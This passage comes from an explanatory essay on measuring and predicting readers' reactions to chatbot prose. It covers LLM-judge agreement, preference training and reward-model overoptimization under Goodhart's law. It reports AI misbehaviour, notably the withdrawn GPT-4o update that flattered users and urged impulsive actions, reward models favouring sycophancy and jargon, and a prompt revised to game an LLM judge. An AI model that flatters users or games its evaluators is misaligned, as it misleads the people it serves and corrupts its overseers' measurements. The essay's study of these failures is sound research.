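| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 25% | 8% | −0.01 |
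| o3-mini | 7% | 42% | 8% | 0.03 |

These results are about what random guessing would produce. Editors would have called about 35% of randomly picked texts slop.

Part of the problem is that the models rarely used the label. Suppose a model calls 8% of texts slop, and the editors agree with each of those labels. It would still miss most of the texts the editors call slop, and its kappa would be only 0.28. A low kappa can therefore mean that a model can't recognise slop, or only that it has a much higher threshold than the editors.

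A measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It needs a score for each text instead of a verdict:

AUROC = P(a slop text scores higher than a text that isn't slop)

Shaib and colleagues tested simple statistical models that used countable features of the text to detect slop. They scored each model by how often it would correctly order a pair of texts, one that the editors called slop and one that they didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best results came from syntax alone, meaning features such as the length of noun phrases, the mix of parts of speech and how deeply clauses nest. One method reached 0.64 and another 0.68, with margins of 0.06 and 0.09, so they would order about two pairs out of three correctly. But syntax was the best of several sets of features, and it wasn't the best on news articles alone,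 so the result may be partly due to chance.

The researchers also had GPT-5 look for one fault at a time and highlight the passages responsible. It marked something in 80% of articles, compared with 82% for people, and the researchers took this as a sign that it largely agreed with people about which articles had problems. They reported a precision of 0.81, the share of the articles it marked that people had also marked. But if people mark 82% of all articles, a program that chose articles at random would have a precision of about 0.82. GPT-5's highlights covered only 3% of the text that people had highlighted. A much smaller model did better after training on the editors' highlights. It found 22% of the highlighted text, and a third of what it marked was right.

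The reward model trained on LAMP also correlated weakly with the editors' verdicts (0.25 for news and 0.15 for search answers). For news, it correlated more strongly with the number of passages they had marked (0.48). This fits the finding that the editors agreed more about individual faults than about the verdict.

The editors' disagreement about verdicts also limits what anyone can conclude about the language models. Over all the texts they shared, the three pairs of editors had an average kappa of zero, so the models agreed with the editors about as well as the editors agreed with each other. The models may have been unable to detect slop, or the labels may have been too inconsistent for any model to do well.

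### Counting habits

Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, didn't try to predict readers' verdicts and simply counted habits. They had 18 recent models write emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages for 112 tasks, up to ten times each, and combined four measures:

score = 0.35 × excess length + 0.30 × repeated openings + 0.20 × uniform paragraphs + 0.15 × stock phrases

Netflix fitted VMAF's formula to viewers' ratings. Roongta and colleagues' score for prose looks similar, but they chose its weights themselves, so it has no established link to what bothers readers.

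The scores were compared with votes from visitors to a website, who saw two outputs for the same task and picked the sloppier one. If the formula worked, models with high scores should have had low ratings from visitors. The correlation was −0.12, with an uncertainty range of −0.55 to 0.37, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or absent. The votes were also very noisy. In a simulation where all 18 models were equally sloppy, the ratings spread out nearly as much as the real ones.

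More votes might not have made the formula work. It mostly measured how often a model began its ten attempts at a task with the same words, which is where the models differed most, and visitors couldn't notice this because they saw only one attempt. A daily user might notice the repetition, which is another reason to measure reactions over weeks.

Counts of faults can correlate with people's judgements in a narrower genre. *Science or Slop?* (2026) reports that a measure of recurring defects in scientific papers was more clearly related to human reviewers' scores than AI detectors and automated reviewers were. But reviewers share many norms and also score the research itself, so this result is weak evidence about cringe.

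### What newer models can do

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini are old models now, and nobody seems to have published the same slop test with models from late 2026. Current models would probably do better on it, but the related evidence doesn't show how much better.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that current models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. But a model that recognises AI prose may still be unable to predict whether it will annoy readers. Pangram had already identified AI prose perfectly on Synthetic Mirror, but was useless at choosing between two texts by people.

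Models that judge fiction have improved. The one in *UniCreative* (2026) matched people's preferences on 80.7% of story pairs, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from early 2025.

The most encouraging result comes from *I’ve Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, a post by the blogger philosophybear, who had two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, score 57 essays from a review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each model read every essay in ten pairings and scored both essays in each pair from 0 to 10. The average of the two models' rankings correlated at 0.76 with the ranking by the blog's readers. Of the five finalists in the sample, four were in the models' top five, and the other came 19th.

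The blogger estimates that the correlation would be about 0.80 if enough people had rated the essays to remove the noise. That correction looks too large, because the corrected figure is only 0.77 if about 32 readers rated each essay and two readers' ratings correlate at 0.5, as the blogger assumes. The sample was also small, and the contest's results may have been in the models' training data, although the blogger thinks this is unlikely.

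Still, 0.76 is impressive next to a kappa of zero, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. The blogger's models had to predict an average, in which individual tastes mostly cancel out. The essays presumably varied more in quality than two replies from the same chatbot do. Language models may already be good at predicting shared taste, even if they can't predict whether a particular copy-editor will call a text slop.

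### Predicting more than the average

A developer who wants to know how many users will cringe needs a prediction of the spread of reactions. Suppose 30% of readers cringe at a reply. A model that predicts "won't cringe" for every reader is right for 70% of them, and no single yes-or-no answer does better. Training for accuracy therefore teaches a model to predict only the majority's reaction.

A proper scoring rule fixes this by giving the best expected score to the true probability. One such rule uses squared error. If the model predicts that a share q of readers will cringe, its expected penalty is

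0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q²

which is smallest at q = 0.3. The penalty is 0.21 there, compared with 0.30 for predicting that nobody will cringe.

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) uses scoring rules of this kind to train LLM judges on individual people's ratings. It learns small corrections for each text and applies them to the judge's internal calculations, leaving the judge itself unchanged. Other methods retrain the whole judge or adjust only its final answer. After training, the system needs no human ratings for a new text. The study covers four judges and 14 benchmarks.

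This could tell a developer that 30% of users will cringe, but not which 30%. A model of individual readers has to include the pairing effect, such as Ana's particular dislike of one letter. A common way to do this is to give each reader a list of learned weights:

predicted rating = text + reader + (reader's weights × text's features)

If Ana's weight for unrequested sympathy is −2 and a letter scores 0.4 on that feature, the last term lowers her predicted rating by 0.8. A personalised reward model works similarly but learns from choices between replies. It gives each reply a separate score for each reader and puts those scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, so it can predict that Ana will prefer one reply and Ben the other.

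Both approaches need several answers from a reader before they can predict her individual reactions. Roongta and colleagues cite a study that fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each of 115 people's votes on chatbots' replies. On average, a person's ranking of the chatbots correlated at only 0.04 with the overall ranking, but a different rating method raised the figure to 0.43, so the lower figure isn't proof that people have almost nothing in common. A ranking based on one person's votes is very noisy, and a personalised model that learns from a few clicks will have the same problem.

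For a new user, the developer can give a language model a profile and ask it to answer as that person would. "Hates being reassured" is probably a much better clue to whether someone minds a chatbot's sympathy than "a 42-year-old nurse from Leeds". Demographic facts may not help much. The women in Vienna who rated abstract paintings were mostly psychology students, so profiles listing their age, sex and education would have been almost identical, yet most of their stable taste was private to each woman.

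### Juries of simulated readers

A developer could also put together a jury by asking several language models or by giving one model several profiles. The developer would hope that the jurors disagree much as real readers do, or at least that their average answer is more accurate than one model's.

The benefit depends on whether the jurors make different mistakes. If their errors are equally large and any two of them correlate at ρ, the average of n jurors keeps this share of one juror's error variance:

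ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

With ρ = 0.6, ten jurors still have 64% of the error variance of one, and a thousand have 60%.

LLM judges seem to share preferences. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examined which attributes of a text each of 19 judges favoured. Even when two judges picked opposite winners, they agreed on 82% to 90% of the attributes for which both had a stable preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that the judgments of models trained on similar data may vary along only a few shared dimensions, while people care about many separate aspects of quality. If so, adding more judges would increase confidence in the combined verdict without bringing it closer to people's judgments.

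On the other hand, averaging the predictions of just two models, Haiku and Opus, made them much more accurate in the essay contest. Both models come from the same company, so even related models can make different enough mistakes for a small jury to be useful. Averaging helps predict readers' average reaction, but a jury whose predictions vary far less than readers' reactions would still underestimate how much readers will disagree.

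### How good could a predictor be?

A predictor's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both for a rubric of undesirable chatbot behaviour. Two people agreed about whether a reply broke a given rule with a kappa of 0.76, and an LLM judge agreed with people at 0.71, which is close to the best anyone could expect on this rubric. For a quality like slop, where editors hardly agree, even a very good model may have a low kappa.

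Raw agreement can hide such problems. Norman (2026) tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers and found that, on MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement.

How well one reader predicts another is a natural standard, but a model can beat it. Take the earlier example in which readers' ratings had variances of 0.2 for shared taste, 0.4 for private taste and 0.1 for noise. If the ratings follow bell curves, a predictor that correlates at r with a reader's ratings will correctly guess which of two texts she'll rate higher with probability

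1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

which gives these figures:

| What the predictor knows | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Another reader's ratings | 59% |
| The true average of all readers | 68% |
| The same reader's earlier ratings | 83% |
| The reader's stable taste, without noise | 88% |

A model with 65% accuracy would beat a typical reader, because a typical reader's ratings contain her own personal taste and noise. A model that ignores who is reading could reach at most 68%. Personalisation could add at most 20 percentage points, raising the limit to 88%.

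Researchers also have to test human readers against the same target as the model. In this example, one reader's ratings correlate at 0.29 with another reader's, but at 0.48 with the average of ten others. If researchers test a model against the average and people against each other, a model with a correlation of 0.45 will seem far better than a human reader even though it is slightly worse. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this kind of problem in evaluations of texts about software. When people disagreed, comparing LLM judges with pooled labels often made the judges appear to match or surpass people.

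A developer who needs to know how many users will cringe can't rely on correlation alone. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out that a judge can correlate perfectly with people and still be consistently too harsh. Similarly, a predictor might rank every reply correctly but estimate that twice as many users will cringe as actually do.

### New readers, new authors, new models

Netflix tested VMAF on clips that it hadn't used for training. A predictor of readers' reactions needs a similar separation, but in more directions.

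If the same readers appear in training and testing, a model can do well by learning which readers rate harshly and which leniently. Testing it on new readers shows whether it has learned anything about people in general. A personalised model needs a few answers from each new reader first, and the researchers should report how many. Similarly, if the same author appears in both sets, the model may learn which authors readers like instead of which qualities they like in the writing.

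Predicting reactions to a new AI model's writing is the hardest test, and the one that matters most to developers, who usually want to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports an automatic evaluation that was right for 94% of pairs when AI models had written both stories, but only 54% when a person had written one. A single figure for all pairs would have hidden this difference. A predictor may also have learned to assume that readers dislike whatever sounds like AI. That assumption would have correctly predicted that the creative-writing students disliked the prompted excerpts, but not that they slightly preferred the fine-tuned ones.

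A predictor that is accurate on a fixed set of new texts may still give poor results when another model learns from it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), some judges of creative writing were more accurate on a fixed test but gave worse results when used to train another model. A model trained on readers' votes scored those results, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought of the stories.

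Readers' reactions also change as they see a phrase more often. A model trained on ratings from a chatbot's first month may predict that readers will find "you're not broken" kind. To find out whether they still do, researchers have to test the model on later ratings from people who have read the phrase many times.

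## Why does training on people's choices produce style that people dislike?

Chatbot prose can displease readers even though developers train chatbots on responses that people chose over others, which should make the prose pleasing on average. The phrase "rather than" is a well-documented example. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that people comparing two chatbot responses tend to choose the one containing the phrase, but that readers of recent research papers find about one use in ten annoying. Both findings can be true because different people made the two kinds of judgement, and they read different amounts of text.

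### The rise of "rather than"

Between 2019 and 2026, use of the phrase in papers on language technology rose from 0.134 to 0.993 times per thousand words. The share of papers that used it at least once rose from 36% to 94%, and the average paper in 2026 used it eight times.

The researchers couldn't tell how much of any 2026 paper a language model had written, so they also had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. In the 200 real papers, all from 2019, the phrase appeared 0.11 times per thousand words. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used it 0.08 times, but GPT-5.6-sol used it 1.62 times and GPT-6-sol 1.98 times. Three recent Claude models, tested on fewer papers, used it between 0.72 and 0.89 times. Models from more than one company therefore have the habit, but machine writing doesn't always produce it, since GPT-4o used the phrase less often than the human authors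 did.

Among other ways of drawing a contrast, "instead of" fell by about a third, while "X, not Y" rose roughly tenfold (after a correction for false matches in the search).

### Which uses annoy, and whom

The study's two author-annotators marked the uses they found annoying, going only by their own reactions. The first marked 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 uses, while the second marked 8.3% and none. Across all the uses, the first marked 91 and the second 66, but only 19 were marked by both. About 6 would be expected by chance, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.18.

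Some of this disagreement is noise, but probably not most of it. Each annotator unknowingly judged 80 uses twice, and the researchers report that both agreed with their own earlier "annoying" labels far more than with the other's. The second annotator wasn't simply more tolerant either, since 47 of the 66 uses they found annoying hadn't annoyed the first.

In the annoying uses, the writer tended to favour one side of the contrast more strongly than in the acceptable ones. GPT-6-sol rated how favourably the writer presented each side, from −2 to +2, without seeing the annotators' labels. In uses that annoyed the first annotator, the preferred option scored 2.2 points above the rejected one, compared with 0.9 points in acceptable uses. For the second annotator, the gaps were 1.6 and 0.9. A typical example is "meaningful signals rather than artifacts", which mostly praises the writer's own choice,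 since nobody sets out to study artifacts. The researchers suspected that many annoying uses reject a straw man, a position nobody holds, but this was hard to measure. Four people coding the same 151 uses found between 7 and 42 straw men.

A second pattern is the disavowal, in which writers decline to make a stronger claim about their own work, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a separate set of about 400 uses from human and GPT papers, the first annotator was annoyed by 52% of disavowals and 9% of other uses, and the second by 21% and 5%. None of the uses from 2019 in that set was a disavowal. When models revised a paper after a critical review, disavowals rose from 11% to 23% of Claude's uses and from 6% to 26% of GPT-6-sol's. A model might do this to answer a complaint about overclaiming, but the study didn't test this. Two language models identified the disavowals,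 and they agreed only moderately with a human coder.

Dislike of AI also doesn't fully explain the annoyance. The first annotator's labels were unrelated to whether a paper seemed machine-written, although the second annotator's labels were related to it.

### What raters and reward models reward

Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for the phrase in four public collections of preference data and calculated how much it changed the odds that a rater would choose a response, after adjusting for length. An odds ratio above 1 means that raters favoured the phrase.

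| Collection | Rater | rather than | instead of | not only … but | not X but Y | X, not Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 1.24 |

If two responses are otherwise equally good, an odds ratio of 1.24 means that people choose the one with "rather than" about 55% of the time. Responses that contain the phrase could also be more careful or more detailed, and people may be choosing them for those qualities instead.

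These preferences don't easily explain why "rather than" became more common in papers, because people favoured "instead of" about as much, yet that phrase became rarer. But these collections of preference data consist of ordinary requests to an assistant, and commercial developers don't publish their own data, which may look different.

To isolate the effect of "rather than", the researchers gave four open reward models three versions of each of 424 sentences from papers: the original, one without the "rather than" clause, and one with a different clause of the same length that drew no contrast. All four models scored the original highest on average. The replacement clause earned between 54% and 70% of the original's advantage over the shortened version, so that share came from having more text there. The rest came from the contrast or from what the clause said, and one replacement per sentence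 isn't enough to separate these. Three of the four models gave a larger bonus to clauses that had annoyed the first annotator than to those the annotator found acceptable. There was no such difference with the second annotator's labels.

Asking a model to be honest may also encourage phrases such as "rather than" and "not X but Y". UltraFeedback added a randomly chosen instruction to each request when collecting responses. An instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only … but" by 32%, compared with an instruction to be helpful. An instruction to state a confidence level raised none of them. Because the instructions were assigned at random, we can conclude that they caused these differences, but the models date from 2023 and the effect on "rather than" is small.

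### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A 55% preference looks too weak to matter, but training can magnify it. Developers usually set up training to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Suppose a phrase adds a fixed amount r to the score of any response that contains it. The ideal solution to this trade-off multiplies the odds of the phrase appearing by

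e^(r/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. A reward model that had learned the HelpSteer3 preference exactly would have e^r = 1.24. With β = 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.24¹⁰, or about 8.6, so a phrase that began in 5% of responses would end up in about 31%. With β = 0.05, it would end up in about 80%. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, but the calculation shows that a strong habit doesn't require raters with strong feelings, or even a faulty reward model.

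It is hard to show in practice that training on people's choices produces style they dislike. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews research on flattery and excessive agreement. Some of that research found that such behaviour grew stronger after preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But the evidence is mostly observational, and it often doesn't show whether the reward model, the training procedure or both were responsible.

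### A cost that no comparison registers

By the earlier calculation, a paper with seven uses has about a 52% chance of annoying a given reader at least once. Zamaraeva and colleagues used each 2026 paper's actual count and estimated that 51% of papers contain a use that annoys the first annotator, 42% contain one that annoys the second, and 63% contain one that annoys either annotator. The estimates assume that each use is equally likely to annoy, no matter how many the paper contains. That seems reasonable, because uses from the 22 papers with 35 or more were at least as annoying as uses from a random sample.

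A rater comparing two short responses usually sees the phrase once. Suppose raters choose the response with the phrase 58% of the time if it doesn't annoy them and 30% of the time if it does. These figures are invented, but with one use in ten annoying, they give

0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.55,

which matches the preference in HelpSteer3. The rare annoyance is already included in that figure, and the phrase still wins. Seven such comparisons produce seven slight votes in its favour, probably from different raters. Nobody in this process reads all seven uses in a row, so nobody has the experience of the paper's reader, who has about an even chance of being annoyed. The comparisons also miss any wear-out from months of meeting the same phrase.

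Comparisons become less informative about a disliked phrase as it spreads. If a share p of responses contains the phrase, two responses to the same prompt will differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 50% when half the responses contain the phrase, but under 10% when 95% do. If both responses contain it, its effect on their scores cancels out, and a rater who hates the phrase still has to choose one of the responses.

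Zamaraeva and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they call a conjecture. They suggest that preference training rewards a disavowal because it looks careful and honest in a single response, while its drawback appears only across a whole paper or literature.

Their most direct test doesn't support this. Tülu 3 8B is a small open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. When writing papers from 2026 abstracts, it used "rather than" 0.44 times per thousand words before preference training and 0.22 times afterwards. The test is weak, because each figure is based on a couple of dozen uses at most and, in the table, Tülu's preference data favoured the phrase only slightly. But GPT-4o's developers also used human feedback, and it uses the phrase no more than human authors did in 2019. Preference training alone therefore isn't enough to produce the habit.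 Something about the data or goals used to train newer commercial models could be enough, but outsiders can't inspect those.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that the "Not X. Y." pattern comes from human feedback and from the advertising copy in models' training text. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compared human writing only with the output of finished chatbots, not with that of the same models before feedback training.

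### Where reward models and people disagree

People chose responses with "rather than", but reward models also give higher scores to some other habits that people reject. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such habits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each habit, they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 answers to add it and then rewrite them again to remove it, so that the two versions differed mainly in that habit. Three people, four open reward models and three commercial LLMs judged each pair.

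- **Length:** the reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, and people chose it 34% of the time.
- **Jargon:** the reward models chose the more technical answer 48% of the time, and people 21%.
- **List formatting:** the reward models chose the more structured answer about 90% of the time, and so did people.
- **Vagueness:** the reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and disagreed with people on more than half the pairs.
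- **Sycophancy:** the reward models were slightly less fond of it than people were. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Across the five habits, the presence of the habit correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Part of that is noise in the human judgements. Their agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. People scored 72% on length and 74% on sycophancy, no better than chance, so no reward model could have matched their judgements closely. But noise can't explain why people chose the longer answer only 34% of the time, because it would have pulled that rate towards 50%.

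The training data of these reward models contains traces of the same habits. In a sample of 2,500 pairs where people had chosen one response, they picked the one with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. They picked the one with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. That is far from the 21% who chose the jargon when it was the main difference. One plausible reason is that in ordinary responses, technical words often come with better information. Raters choose the information, and the reward model learns to like the words. (Extra training examples can reduce some of these biases.)

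### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of this problem in a product. According to the more detailed of the company's two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

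Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with other users', and those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

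The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its second, OpenAI said it thought several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made it worse in some cases. OpenAI called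 this an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. Good ratings were therefore poor evidence that training on them had been a good idea.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and consider blocking launches over problems of personality or behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback and to let users choose between several default personalities. Complaints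 about tone continued, and less than a year later OpenAI promised to make another model less "cringe".

### Different faults, different causes

There are at least four explanations for why training on choices goes wrong, and the evidence for them comes from different cases.

The raters may have different tastes from the users. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the words that chatbots overuse by comparing a Llama model before and after Meta trained it to be an assistant, which included training on preferences. The later version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, up from 0.6, and "underscore" 125 times, up from 4. The researchers also recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers technology companies often hire as raters. These people chose between two scientific abstracts of similar length, and picked the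 one with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent when each person gave up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a preference 2.4 points above an even split could easily be chance. The experiment also didn't include typical chatbot users for comparison, so it can't show that raters and users differ. The earlier comparison is better evidence that groups differ, because general readers preferred the writing of prompted chatbots and creative-writing students disliked it.

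Different tastes can't be the whole explanation, because the problem also appears when the raters are the users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly to earn the heart reactions that users can add to its messages. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts. Its tone also became bubblier, and it said goodbye too often, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. About 0.1% of messages had received a heart before, so the gain was about 28 hearts per 100,000 messages. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, or about 2,100 more messages per 100,000.

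Another explanation is that raters decide too quickly. A rater who skims an unfamiliar text may take a scholarly word or a tidy list as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward had to exclude 158 of their 400 participants for failing attention checks, which were instructions placed mid-abstract to click a particular button. Bharadwaj and colleagues required a written reason for each choice, and their participants mostly rejected jargon. That result fits the explanation, but the two studies used different people and texts. A proper test would randomly assign raters to two groups, give both the same pairs, and hurry only one group.

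Raters also lack the user's history of reading the model's writing. The arithmetic of repeated phrases and OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback support this explanation, but direct evidence that annoyance grows with exposure is mixed. The first annotator of "rather than" felt increasingly annoyed by the phrase, yet marked nearly the same share of 2026 uses in both batches, 11.5% and 11.6%. The second annotator's share rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. People can also come to dislike something they chose for themselves. Abdulhai, White and colleagues let 55 people use a language model however they liked while writing an essay, in a study reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). Those who relied on it heavily were more likely to say afterwards that the essay was less creative and not in their own voice. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the study can't show that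 heavy use caused the difference.

Finally, people may have chosen well, but the reward model may have learned the wrong thing from their choices. This explanation has the strongest evidence, because Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models and people on the same pairs of answers.

Reward-model error is the most convincing explanation for jargon and unnecessary length, since people rejected both when they were the main difference between responses. It explains less about "rather than", because the human raters also favoured responses containing the phrase. Readers' dislike of repetition is a better explanation for that phrase, though still a conjecture. The flattery in GPT-4o came at least partly from users' own ratings, so hiring raters more like the users would probably not have prevented it.

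## Does Goodhart's law apply when the reaction is itself the goal?

The users who gave a thumbs-up to GPT-4o's flattery presumably liked it. That makes the flattery an odd example of Goodhart's law, which requires a gap between the measure and the goal. School exams have such a gap, because a pupil can memorise last year's answers without learning any chemistry. But if a reply is cringeworthy only because it makes readers cringe, a reply that doesn't make them cringe has apparently solved the problem, however the system produced it.

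### Why there might be no gap

A comedian who tries out jokes and keeps the ones that get laughs is optimizing a reaction. People don't accuse her of gaming the measure, because laughs are the goal rather than an estimate of some hidden funniness. On a dispositional theory of cringe, a developer who keeps wording that doesn't make readers wince is doing the same thing.

The chatbot might still become too bland to enjoy, but boredom is also a reaction, so the developer can add it to the measure, along with irritation and anything else readers feel. Once the measure includes every reaction that matters, the system can't improve its score at the expense of an important reaction that isn't measured.

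Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every output correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. If every reader politely understates her cringing by one point, the least cringeworthy reply still gets the best score.

This is a good argument, and it shows that Goodhart's law isn't inevitable. But it assumes that the developer is measuring the reactions themselves, for all the readers who count and for as long as they keep reading. Actual measures fall short of this in several ways:

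| Gap between | Example | Would perfect measurement close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report and reaction | A reader winces at a kind reply but is too polite to say so | Yes |
| Sampled and target readers | The raters have never used a chatbot | Yes, if it covered every target reader |
| First impression and later reaction | A phrase is touching once and unbearable after months | Only once the months have passed |
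| Predictor and people | A reward model likes a reply that people dislike | Yes, but people would have to read every reply |
| Caused and merited reaction | A user loves the praise for a hopeless business plan | No |

Readers' politeness is harmless if it affects their reports on all replies equally, but it probably doesn't. People may be more reluctant to complain about presumptuous sympathy than about a bad joke. A system trained on their reports would then learn that such sympathy is safer than humour, even if both make readers wince equally often.

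A predictor's scores can differ greatly from people's reactions. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score gibberish above answers by GPT-5. More ordinary failures are harder to notice. Wahi describes a system whose developers were revising its prompt to satisfy an LLM judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded. This raised the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

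Even perfect measurement can't show today how a reader will feel next year. A developer can run a year-long study, but has to release something in the meantime, and by the end of the year readers will have used other chatbots and read other phrases.

Better data can't close the last gap, between the reaction a user has and the reaction that would be fitting. It would only confirm that the user with the hopeless business plan was delighted. Someone who denies that reactions can be more or less fitting will say this gap doesn't exist. But even they can accept that there may be a gap between first and later reactions, since the user might be furious six months later when the business fails.

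### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a developer generates 100 replies and picks the one with the best score, where

measure = goal + error

The goal is how well the target readers would really react. If the goal and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the measure, which is their sum, has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply scores about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5 on the measure.

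Part of that score is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero is

expected goal = measure × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

If the goal and the measurement error have equal variances, half of the winning reply's score reflects the goal, so the reply is about 1.8 on the goal. A developer who could see the goal directly would have reached 2.5. The winner's score is twice its value on the goal, but the reply is still much better than a random one.

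Better measurement recovers some of the loss. In the earlier example of readers with shared and private tastes, choosing the best of 100 texts by one reader's ratings would gain 1.3 standard deviations of shared taste. Choosing by the average rating of ten readers would gain 2.2, and by the average of fifty, 2.4. Adding more readers beyond fifty would help very little.

If this were the only kind of error, more optimization would always help, although the score would exaggerate how much.

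### When more optimization makes things worse

Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a chatbot against a reward model doesn't always improve its answers. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. It labelled about 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

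At first both scores rose. Then the large model's score peaked and fell while the small models' scores kept climbing. For picking the best of n replies, the large model's score followed

true score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the chatbot's usual output, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. The researchers settled on this formula using n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

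Independent bell-curve errors can't produce such a fall, but errors with heavy tails can, meaning errors whose extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. As a crude example, suppose the predictor mistakenly adds anywhere from hundreds to millions of points to one reply in 1,000, regardless of its quality. If the pool contains any such replies, the one with the biggest bonus gets the highest score, and on average it is no better than a random reply.

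| Replies to choose from | Winner's score, bell-curve error | Winner's goal, bell-curve error | Winner's goal, with rare huge bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A developer who tested this predictor on 100 replies would probably see nothing wrong with it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of the result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the error is independent of the goal and has much heavier tails, then as the developer demands higher scores, the expected value of the goal approaches that of a random reply.

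They also proved that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may not prevent this. If some reply scores a million points, a chatbot that writes it once in 100,000 responses raises its average score by 10 points and otherwise behaves as before. When the errors are light-tailed and independent, the goal can keep rising as the developer relaxes the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. This evidence is inconclusive because a search could find extreme cases that random samples miss, and the errors probably aren't independent of the goal.

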